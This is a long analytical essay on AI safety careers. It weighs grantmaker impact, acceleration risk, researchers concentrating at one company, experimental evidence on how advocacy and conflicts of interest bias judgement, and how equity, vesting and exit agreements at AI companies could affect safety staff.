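Because a grantmaker directs so much money, small differences in judgement can matter a great deal. Suppose she directs $20 million a year and her grants do 5% more good per dollar than the next-best candidate's would. If the funder would certainly have hired that candidate instead, choosing her is worth an extra $1 million in grants a year. If her grants do 5% less good per dollar, the loss is the same size.

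The gain is larger if nobody else would have taken the job. If there is a 30% chance that the post would have stayed empty, and money she doesn't move does no good at all (an extreme assumption), the formula gives 0.3 × $21 million + 0.7 × $1 million = $7 million. But a funder can spend the money later, or a colleague can make some of the same grants. If the money loses only a fifth of its value when the post is empty, the gain falls to 0.3 × $5 million + 0.7 × $1 million = $2.2 million. So her impact depends heavily on how much value the money loses when it is delayed, and someone who expects transformative AI within a few years will think it loses a lot.

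Coefficient Giving's staff say good grantmakers are now harder to find than money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), an article by one of them, a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and could plausibly move over $100 million. The author says the funder routinely hires fewer people than it planned, and that when a strong candidate declines an offer, the funder often ends up with one fewer grantmaker, which means a high p in the formula. The article was a job advertisement, so its claims need some outside support.

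The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that compares the main funders, add up to roughly $550 million in grants in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. The staff listed total only about 110, and not all of them choose grants. The OpenAI Foundation's AI safety grantmaking is listed as having two staff, with expected grants of $250 million. Many of these figures are the compiler's best guesses, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. Still, total grants are expected to roughly triple in a year, and no count of safety researchers suggests that their number is growing that fast.

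The best objection came from a reader of the job advertisement who sometimes helps choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. He could immediately name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million, including METR and Apollo Research. The fund hires people temporarily, and they give away millions after a month or two of investigation. He asked why Coefficient Giving can't do the same if this works.

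The author replied that good organisations can lack money for several reasons. Some want funders other than Coefficient Giving, and money from elsewhere is scarcer. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Coefficient Giving's staff haven't had time to investigate others, and this is the only one of these reasons that reflects a shortage of grantmakers. The author also said that new staff would spend much of their time planning strategy and finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than choosing among applications.

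Coefficient Giving has also argued that money is too scarce. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it said it could typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety dollar from Good Ventures, its main source of money. Both claims can be true if some organisations need money from other donors while Coefficient Giving lacks the staff to give out its own. In that case, a grantmaker who advises new donors might relieve both shortages.

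Some applicants may be easy to replace even though grantmakers are scarce. The author said some generalist posts suit people straight out of university, but the funder can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Another reader pointed out that the young hires named as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Someone with an offer has good reason to think the post might otherwise stay empty, but someone still thinking of applying knows much less about whether it would. Because each grantmaker controls so much money, she can do as much harm as good. One commenter cited the funder's early grant to OpenAI as a warning.

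### Whether one more person speeds up AI

People disagree most about the formula's last term, a. An anonymous expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours thinks it is very small for an individual. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds about 1/6,000 to the field. The expert thinks an addition this small is worth making for the skills and contacts the person could later bring to safety work, or for the chance to lead a new area of it.

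If AI would otherwise reach some dangerous level in ten years, and each researcher speeds up the field by 1/6,000, one more researcher brings that date forward by about 15 hours. But many conference authors work on things that have little to do with the most capable models, so they are a poor comparison for the staff of a leading AI company. If 500 people did most of the work that matters, an equal share for each would be about a week. The real effect could also be smaller than an equal share, since companies may be short of computing power rather than people.

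Losing even 15 hours could matter. If an extra year of preparation would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, losing 15 hours raises that risk by about one in 60,000, and her later safety work has to reduce it by more than that to make up for the loss. The expert doubts that time is worth that much today, and thinks it matters more to be in a good position when the most dangerous systems are close. People who think those systems are already close will disagree. The expert also says the argument doesn't apply to large actors such as major companies or funders, so a grantmaker who moves tens of millions of dollars can't easily rely on it. 80,000 Hours doesn't dismiss the argument, but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical acts.

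Safety researchers have a different problem, because some of their work, such as training on human ratings, also makes AI products better. A company that can control its models well enough to sell them earns more money to train the next ones. Critics worry that a test for a dangerous ability gives developers something to optimise, and that interpretability research could show them how to build more efficient models. Even research that developers can't use in these ways can reassure a company that it is safe to build a larger model.

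*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the people who went on to run Anthropic repeatedly chose work that sped up AI considerably, and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. Its author admits to writing out of concern about this. The replaceability problem applies here again, because their work may have come before an advance without being necessary for it. The right comparison is with how soon someone else would have done the same work. An early researcher who finds a powerful method is much harder to replace than one of hundreds who improve it later.

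80,000 Hours expects work after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, to accelerate AI less than pretraining does. But that work still attracts customers and investment, which pay for more pretraining. So a safety researcher who works on a model's behaviour probably accelerates AI less than a pretraining engineer does, though she can't assume her effect is zero.

Acceleration could even lower the risk. 80,000 Hours describe a possible "hardware overhang", in which research slows down but the world keeps building chips. When research picks up again, developers can suddenly use far more computing power, and society has less time to adapt to each new generation of models. A careful company might also get ahead of reckless ones and use its position to set standards or warn governments. If either argument is right, a could be negative for someone who helps that company.

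The argument for a careful company depends on what it does with its lead. Suppose an engineer's work lengthens that lead by a month but brings the most dangerous systems two weeks closer for everyone. The world benefits only if the company spends enough of the extra month on safety and its rivals don't speed up in response. The companies also compete for the same chips, talent and investors, so a gain for one may partly slow another. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading company can do. But he distrusts any argument that relies on it doing them at crippling commercial cost, and he wishes he were more confident that it would leave the race if that became the right choice. An engineer who joins to help the careful company win is relying on it to make that choice much more than a safety researcher is, because the researcher's findings would be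 useful at any company.

### Too many safety researchers in one place

The formula covers one hire at a time, so it leaves out the effects of many safety researchers choosing the same employer. Carlsmith listed several drawbacks of this concentration when he joined Anthropic. Researchers who work together may start to think alike. People in the field may become less willing to criticise a company that employs their friends or that they hope to join, and jobs there may become too prestigious. Some of the staff would be more useful elsewhere. If Anthropic fails or behaves badly, much of the field's talent will be in the wrong place.

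He accepted these drawbacks mainly because he thought he could do his work on Claude's character notably better at Anthropic than anywhere else, and because he saw a benefit in having more colleagues who care about the same problems. Beyond that, he said he was mostly just putting up with the drawbacks. The first reason is a good one for him, but it doesn't apply to a researcher whose work would go equally well at AISI or Google DeepMind.

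It is hard to tell how concentrated the field is. In the 2025 tally, Anthropic's technical safety staff made up only 6% of the technical field. Google DeepMind had 30 and OpenAI had 15, while AISI had 50, more than any company.

Glass.ai's March 2026 count for Olson looks very different from the earlier tally, and puts Anthropic's share of the safety staff at the four companies at 32%. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI, compared with 25 technical and governance staff before. Hiring probably can't explain an eightfold difference in six months, so the two counts must use very different definitions of safety staff. If the later figures are right, OpenAI has more safety staff than Anthropic.

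Headcounts may also miss the concentration of talent that worries Carlsmith. In one online debate, a participant estimated that Anthropic employs about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has supplied many of the field's researchers. He weighted people by ability in private spreadsheets, so outsiders can't check the weights, and another participant doubted the result. Still, it makes sense to account for ability, because losing the field's ten best researchers to one employer could matter more than losing a hundred average ones.

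Mark Xu's *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, which predates both counts, argues that safety researchers should spread out across companies. Google DeepMind has a lot of computing power and could well build the most capable models, so he thinks safety researchers should want it to have a strong safety department. He had heard that many join Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, and he suspects they prefer Anthropic partly because its stronger safety culture makes it a nicer place to work. One more researcher may make more difference at a company that is less pleasant to work for.

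Some readers disagreed, arguing that strong researchers learn from each other, so a large group in one place might produce more than the same people would separately. One guessed that Anthropic gives its safety staff more computing power per person. Another thought that Google DeepMind was too large and bureaucratic for a few researchers to change, while Anthropic might still become good enough to be worth having. That last argument matters most to someone who hopes to influence the company, since a researcher who mainly wants to publish useful findings can do so at either. A member of Google DeepMind's safety team replied that every leading company needs a good safety team.

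Xu thought the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind mattered less than whether to join an AI company at all. He warned that the public might one day see former employees as corrupted, particularly after an AI disaster. One reader replied by naming three researchers who had left AI companies and done well outside them. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a nonprofit and then to the US government's AI safety institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google and OpenAI before becoming chief scientist at the institute's British counterpart. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR. Xu answered that he didn't think safety staff were seen as corrupted yet, but he worried about how people would see such careers in future.

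## Experiments on how money and colleagues affect judgement

Whether working at an AI company distorts people's judgement is a separate question from what the public will think of former staff. Comparing staff with outsiders wouldn't show the job's effect, because people who join an AI company may already have trusted it more. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random. Psychologists and economists have tested whether taking a side or a payment distorts judgement, but mostly on students who spent an hour or so on somebody else's dispute, which is very different from spending several years at Anthropic.

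### Taking a side

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind for *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each person said what a fair settlement would be and guessed what a judge with the same file had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, which determined how they split $10 of real money, and they lost some of that money to legal fees every five minutes. If they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

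Some pairs learned who was plaintiff and who was defendant before they read the case file, and the others learned afterwards. Everyone had the same facts and incentives when they bargained, but the pairs who knew their side while reading settled less often. This is probably because people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Across a series of such experiments, plaintiffs' guesses about the award were on average almost twice as high as defendants', according to Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*.

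The finding about failed settlements has only partly replicated. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a real effect and no effect, mostly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, which seems too favourable a reading of these results.

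There is better evidence that taking a side changes what people predict. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise in which 391 students at two leading American law schools took part in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. They were randomly assigned to be counsel for either side or the judge, and then predicted anonymously who would win the real case. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued against it. The judges were in between. Most of the students had learned their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier.

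In the last two semesters, Spamann reminded half the students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect, although a test on only some of the classes could have missed a small one. Babcock and colleagues had found that warning people about the bias didn't reduce it either. The people they warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

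Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did work. Babcock and colleagues ran the motorcycle case again with 98 business students and had about half of them make such a list before bargaining. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $22,000 to under $5,000. Only one of the 23 pairs who made lists failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. This is a single small study, but it fits earlier research in which people became less overconfident when they had to write down arguments against their own view.

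If two randomly assigned groups make different predictions, at least one group must be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. So someone who spends her days campaigning against AI companies may be as biased as someone who works for one.

### Working for a client

The people in the motorcycle case stood to gain from their own side's success. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied people who worked for someone else, which is closer to an employee's position.

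Their first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms. Each auditor judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Experience made no difference. The auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the difference in approvals was only just statistically significant, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction but not significantly.

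In the other two experiments, groups of four people played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Each experiment had 112 participants, 56 of them agents. The agents advised their clients on the price of a company, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were instructed to be as impartial as they could in this valuation, and would earn $3 if it came within $3 million of one by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel had valued the company at $14 million.

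| Average private valuation | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, which varied pay | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Third experiment, which varied closeness to the client | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

The two groups' private valuations were far apart, which suggests that the agents believed their own advice. If the agents had only been telling clients what they wanted to hear, both groups' private valuations should have been close to $14 million.

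The second experiment also compared three ways of paying agents: a flat $9, a share of the client's gains, or a bonus of up to $10 at the client's discretion. The method of payment did not significantly affect the bias in their private valuations. Agents on a flat fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it. This is relevant to whether safety staff should hold equity, which is disputed, because an employee without shares might still be biased towards her employer.

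But the experiment doesn't show that equity is harmless. Its 56 agents were split between two roles and three pay schemes, leaving only about nine people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The sums were also tiny. Agents who shared in the client's gains earned 50 cents for each $1 million improvement in the price, or $2.50 for $5 million, while a safety researcher's shares might be worth several years' salary.

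The agents knew that their roles had affected their valuations, but they underestimated how much. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% of agents were that close. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had already proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

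The agents' bias appeared in all three of these experiments, and Spamann found a similar bias in a quite different task. That makes the basic effect fairly credible, even though the null results on pay are weak.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. A researcher who writes about AI policy, for example, might mention that she works for OpenAI and owns shares in it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can backfire. People who know about an adviser's conflict of interest generally don't discount the advice enough. The adviser may also exaggerate more after disclosing the conflict, partly because she feels entitled to once she has warned people, and partly to offset the discount she expects.

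Suppose that something is worth $100, and an adviser who hasn't disclosed her interest says it is worth $120. Her client believes her and is wrong by $20. If she discloses the interest and says $140, and the client knocks off only $10, he is now wrong by $30. The warning has made him worse off. (These figures are invented.)

The same researchers ran further experiments on both of the adviser's motives in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had agents tell clients about the values of jars of coins. The agents stood to gain if a client thought a particular jar was worth more. Deck and Tracy too concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where agents compete for clients.

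Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure works better, particularly when advisers face feedback, sanctions or social norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is obviously lying on purpose, which is unrealistic. Cain was the first author of the original study, so he is defending his own result. But his reply fits AI safety quite well, because the problem there is more likely to be a researcher who sincerely believes what she says. A reader who learns that she owns shares still can't tell how much to discount her opinion. Readers have the same difficulty when a funder discloses its staff's ties to AI companies.

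Even so, disclosure gives readers a reason to look for a second opinion. It is a poor substitute for removing the conflict of interest, but these experiments are not a good reason to hide one.

### Who pays for the research

Drug trials provide some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory, where careers and large sums are at stake. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, combined 48 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that the product worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that the product was beneficial, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. Cochrane's 2017 update, which covered 75 papers and more than 8,000 trials, reached the same or similar results as earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption,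 the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Nobody assigned the sponsors at random, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference is due to bias. A company may pay for a big trial only when it is fairly confident in the drug, and its trials would then have better results even if everyone involved was honest. It might also test the drug against a weak competitor, or leave disappointing results unpublished. Either would mislead doctors without any scientist misjudging the data.

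*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined more recent trials. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the 303 trials that industry funded entirely, and in 80% of the 106 that it funded jointly with others. Both rates are probably higher than those for drug trials in general, because successful trials may attract more citations.

Not every review finds a significant link between a trial's funder and its conclusion. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covered 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients, and found none. But 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials were positive (80%), compared with seven of the 11 with other declared funding (64%). With so few independent trials, the review could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

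There is much less direct evidence on AI research, partly because the comparison is harder to make. A drug trial has a sponsor, a product and an outcome that counts as success, and other researchers can often run a similar trial. In interpretability research, it is much less clear what counts as a favourable result. The closest equivalent to a drug trial is a company's safety test of its own finished model. A good study would compare many such tests with outsiders' tests of the same models, but outsiders need enough access from the companies to run theirs.

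*How Basic Scientists Help* reports that less is known about how industry funding affects basic science than clinical trials, although it describes the existing evidence as worrying. So the Cochrane reviews are a better reason to doubt a company's evaluation of its own product than to doubt a theoretical paper by its staff. Industry money could also influence which questions AI researchers study, and comparing results wouldn't reveal that, however carefully the researchers had worked.

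### Colleagues

People can become biased towards their own group even when no money is involved. In a 1954 study described by Babcock and colleagues, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a football game between the two universities and counted the fouls. Each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did. But the students had chosen their universities, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

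In research on accountability, people who have to answer to someone whose preferences they know tend to move their judgements towards those preferences. A safety researcher is usually in this position, because she knows what her manager hopes she will find. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than those who felt accountable to others in their own firm.

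Moore and colleagues suggest that social pressure may change beliefs more than money does because people can use money as an excuse. Someone who praises a product for a fee can tell herself she did it for the money, and privately keep her doubts. If she praises it out of loyalty, she has to either accept that she said something she doesn't believe or start to believe it, and believing it is more comfortable. On this theory, a researcher who often defends her company to sceptical friends might talk herself into agreeing with it, whether or not she owns any shares.

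The theory is plausible, but they offered it after the pay schemes had failed to show an effect, and their third experiment gives it little support. Some agents spent a few minutes chatting with their clients about their home towns and hobbies, some sat next to them but only exchanged paperwork, and some never met them. The amount of contact had no significant effect on the bias. Agents who never met their clients erred in the client's favour by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this difference could be chance. So there is good evidence that working for someone biases people, but not that friendship adds to the bias or that colleagues matter more than money.

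A few minutes of small talk is also a poor imitation of a workplace. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, discuss a more realistic case, pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides tended to choose comparison districts that suited them. The negotiators had real interests at stake, but Autor points out that they may have been speaking strategically rather than saying what they believed.

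Bias would be hard to separate from learning in an AI company. Colleagues there know things that outsiders don't, so a new researcher who moves towards their views may be better informed. If she becomes less worried about a model after six months, she may not be able to tell whether she changed her mind because she saw good evidence that it is safe or because she spent every day with people who think so.

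### From the laboratory to an AI company

Nobody knows whether years in a job would make these biases stronger. Spamann's students disagreed less when they learned their roles five days before arguing rather than just before, but the two groups also had different reading. He cites another study in which law students were still biased at the end of a moot court competition, after a median of more than 30 hours' work. Staff at an AI company have far longer both to absorb its point of view and to discover its faults, and they can also leave.

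Experience might cure a bias if it came with clear feedback. Babcock and colleagues doubt that it cures the bias even in people who go to court often, since a litigant who keeps losing can blame unfair judges. An AI safety researcher gets less feedback still. If she thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and none happens, she learns little about whether 1% was right.

The effect probably also depends on her duties. Most of these experiments put people in the role of advocate, which at an AI company most resembles the work of staff who defend it to regulators or the press. A tester whose job is to break the model's safeguards has a reason to find faults, which may offset some of the bias or even make her too pessimistic. That offset may not be reliable, since auditors are also meant to be sceptical, and they were still more lenient when they imagined that the company had hired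 them.

The experiments give candidates little reason to expect, as many do, that they would notice if a job started to distort their judgement. People who knew about the bias thought they were immune, and those who admitted to being biased greatly underestimated it. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case worked better than trying to be neutral. Before a safety researcher gives her view on releasing a model, she could write down the best reasons to delay it and ask someone outside the company to add to the list.

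## Pay, equity and contracts at AI companies

The agents in the valuation experiments could earn a few dollars by favouring their clients, whereas a safety researcher at Anthropic may have several million dollars that depend on the company's share price. To judge how much that could influence her decisions, she needs to know how the company structures her pay, when she can sell her equity, and what the company may ask her to sign when she leaves.

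### How an offer is built

Lessin's *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It* explains that technology start-ups usually pay a cash salary plus equity that vests over time. Early employees mostly get options, which let them buy shares later at a price set at the start. Later employees get restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares on the vesting dates. Equity commonly vests over four years, with nothing vesting before the first anniversary, so someone who resigns after eleven months gets no equity.

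Job postings, such as OpenAI's with base pay of up to $445,000, give the salary range but seldom the equity. Anthropic's prospectus is more useful for equity. According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, the company's board approved about 91 million RSUs worth $5.8 billion after the end of June 2026. Mowshowitz found a headcount of about 5,300 in the prospectus, which makes the average grant nearly $1.1 million per employee. Few people will have received the average, since senior recruits presumably got far more than junior ones. Employees also have to stay at the company to receive their shares.

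According to Built In, a jobs site, Anthropic's pay is at the top of the market but fixed by level, and even a candidate with a competing offer has little room to negotiate.

Figures on internet forums are less reliable. A commenter on Carlsmith's announcement wrote that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000. The commenter also claimed that Carlsmith could have earned at most $184,000 at Open Philanthropy, based on a salary in its tax filing, but withdrew this when another reader pointed out that the funder also employed many people through a company that doesn't file such returns. AI companies very probably pay more than funders, but we can't infer how much more from this exchange.

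The value of an offer also depends on when someone accepted it. According to Protos, investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share for Anthropic in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November 2026. At that price, shares worth $200,000 in March 2025 would be worth about $3.1 million, more than most people earn in salary in a decade. Someone who joined in November 2026 has had no such gain, and her shares could easily fall.

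### When staff can sell

Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. Anthropic held one in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, less than a third of the November price. The sellers included its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share that raised a record $81.3 billion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. A lock-up prevents most holders from selling the rest for up to 180 days, and prevents the founders from selling for up to 365 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Many employees can't even give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, *Anthropic's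 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen by more than a fifth by the end of the third day. An employee with 50,000 shares would have lost about $1.2 million on paper and could have sold only a tenth of her holding.

OpenAI is still private. In September 2026 it was preparing its own public offering, at a reported value of more than $1 trillion, but the date had slipped towards 2027 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been publicly traded for two decades and earns most of its money from advertising. A delay to one AI model would probably move Alphabet's shares less than Anthropic's, so safety staff at Google DeepMind may have a milder conflict of interest.

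Employees who resign normally give up their unvested shares. 80,000 Hours reports that some people therefore stay longer than they think they should, a problem known as "golden handcuffs". A rising share price makes this worse, because leaving means giving up more money. Some people leave anyway, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic's leaders reportedly worry that the prospect of wealth attracts people who care more about money than the mission, and Fore (2026) reports that the company has started asking job candidates a question about this.

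### What a delay could cost an employee

Suppose a safety researcher earns a salary of $300,000. She has 20,000 unvested shares and 30,000 vested ones that she can't yet sell, and the share price is $90. Her team is about to advise on whether to release a new model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What the company does | Fall in share price | Loss on unvested shares | Loss on all her shares | Total in years of salary |
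|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays the model for a few months | 10% | $180,000 | $450,000 | 1.5 |
| Delays it for a year and loses customers | 25% | $450,000 | $1,125,000 | 3.75 |
| Stops training stronger models | 60% | $1,080,000 | $2,700,000 | 9 |

A fall of 10% isn't far-fetched, since Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading. But the table assumes that investors dislike delay, and sometimes they would dislike the release more. If the model hacked a customer, the share price might fall further than it would have after a few months' delay, so her shares would give her a reason to be careful. They give her no such reason when the harm falls on people outside the company and nobody makes the company pay for it. Nor do they help against the worst outcome, because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

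She also doesn't decide alone. If her advice raises the chance of the short delay by ten percentage points, it costs her an expected $45,000, or about eight weeks' salary. That is enough for her to notice, but a conscientious person could well ignore it.

The founders have both more power and more money at stake. The seven have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, a portion worth $112 billion at the offering price. Their whole stake was therefore worth about $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion each. A 10% fall in its value would cost each founder about $2 billion on average, including $400 million from the 20% they plan to keep.

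Anthropic can legally accept such losses because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Few people would lose more money than he would by keeping that promise.

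### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

When Carlsmith announced his move, a critic asked in the comments why he felt comfortable taking equity. The critic thought that, as a basic precaution, people who help design Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if their own work suggests that further training or release is unsafe. The critic added that people with influence over risk assessments would ideally also sell their shares in other AI companies, but admitted that this is difficult when AI makes up so much of the stock market.

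Another Anthropic employee replied that he held equity but didn't think it affected his decisions much. He regularly argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember thinking about his shares while doing so. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half his equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. He had considered irrevocably committing all of it, mainly because it might one day be useful to have an employee who visibly lacked this bias.

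A third participant objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders should take this risk seriously. He also said that plenty of other things biased him, such as his friends at work, his stable and prestigious job, his wish not to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. He was confident that the shares added very little to these biases. The valuation experiments give more support to his claim that these other things bias him than to his claim that the shares add little.

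The critic's best reply was that a safety researcher will get mixed test results, not a report that says humanity will die if the company releases a model. Even honourable people can talk themselves into interpreting mixed results in the way that suits them. The critic argued that this is why society generally doesn't want people with a lot of power to have extreme conflicts of interest.

Other participants disagreed about how equity affects a person's credibility. A warning may be more convincing from someone who loses money by giving it, and one commenter imagined an employee telling colleagues that a delay would hurt her shares as much as theirs. The same commenter thought it is better to have no shares when speaking to the public. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, and many already believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

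Carlsmith conceded most of the critic's case. Staff who hold equity and influence the trade-off between safety and profit will lose money by choosing safety. He said this might distort their beliefs about the risk, or they might see the risk clearly and still prefer the choice that makes them rich. He thought refusing equity would help a lot with both problems, although employees paid only in cash may also hesitate to annoy their employer.

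He decided for now to take the equity anyway, partly so that he could donate money. He guessed that many altruists should be glad on balance that Anthropic's staff hadn't all refused their shares. He also wanted security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons weren't altruistic. He would reconsider once he knew the job better, and might then give up the equity.

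The critic's argument is strongest for people who advise on releases or set the rules for them. It is much weaker for a researcher who studies what happens inside old models, because her findings rarely stop a launch. Carlsmith's job is somewhere in between. He partly acknowledged a weakness in his plan to wait, which is that he would be reconsidering after the job had begun to influence him and with more money at stake.

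### Ways of reducing the conflict

Refusing equity removes an employee's direct financial stake in the company, but it is expensive and takes away some formal influence. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as allotting employees' special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares each person has pledged to charity, and an employee without equity has no shares to pledge.

A company could instead pay its safety staff entirely in cash. Carlsmith worried that if this left them with less than other staff, good researchers who care somewhat about money would choose capabilities work. Matching the shares' value on the day of the offer wouldn't fully solve this. A researcher who took $200,000 in cash instead of shares in March 2025 would have missed a gain of about $2.9 million by November 2026. Still, cash pay seems the best remedy for the few people who sign off on releases, since the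 company bears the cost and nobody has to volunteer.

Donation pledges are more popular. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, according to Canelakes, and the company matches their gifts with its own shares. Plan documents filed with the prospectus confirm the ratios that circulated on forums, which are three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees. The lower ratio applies to offer letters dated 17 May 2024 or later, according to the plan as quoted by Protos, though one online account put the change in 2025. Built In confirms that the one-for-one match covers up to a quarter of an employee's equity grant. For early employees the limit is half, according to an old job advertisement and a staff member's account.

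Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Some of the money from those shares will probably fund safety grants.

An employee who pledges shares to charity has less to lose personally if the share price falls, but the match means her charities have more to lose. If the price fell by 10%, the researcher's 50,000 shares at $90 would lose $450,000 in value, before counting the match.

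| Her pledge | Her own loss | Her charities' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $450,000 | $0 | $450,000 |
| A quarter, matched one for one | $337,500 | $225,000 | $562,500 |
| Half, matched three for one | $225,000 | $900,000 | $1,125,000 |

If she cares about her charities as much as about herself, the generous match makes a delay two and a half times as costly to her. The employee who defended holding his shares acknowledged that pledged money is still a source of bias. The match may also make it harder for her to leave. It applies to vested shares, so if she left early, her charities would lose both the gift and the match.

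The founders' pledges are not binding. Canelakes reports that the prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. This matters because a founder who can revoke his pledge still has his whole stake to lose.

Once the lock-up ends, a simpler option for Anthropic's staff will be to sell their shares as they vest and invest the money elsewhere. This would also help someone who later applies to a government or an independent evaluator, since 80,000 Hours warns that such employers may worry about a remaining stake. Staff would still have a stake through their unvested shares, and an ordinary index fund would still expose them to AI. Anthropic itself may soon be eligible for the Nasdaq-100, which many funds track.

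Savings make it easier to resign, though they don't remove the conflict. Carlsmith planned to arrange his spending so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A researcher who lives on $100,000 a year and keeps $200,000 in cash can go two years without a salary. If she needs her shares to vest to pay her mortgage, she can't afford to be fired. Saving is the only one of these measures that an employee can take without anyone's permission, and she can start with her first paycheck.

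### Exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' equity to get them to sign non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested, whereas ordinary golden handcuffs use unvested shares to keep employees from leaving. 80,000 Hours notes that the agreements forbade employees to criticise the company or to acknowledge that the agreements existed.

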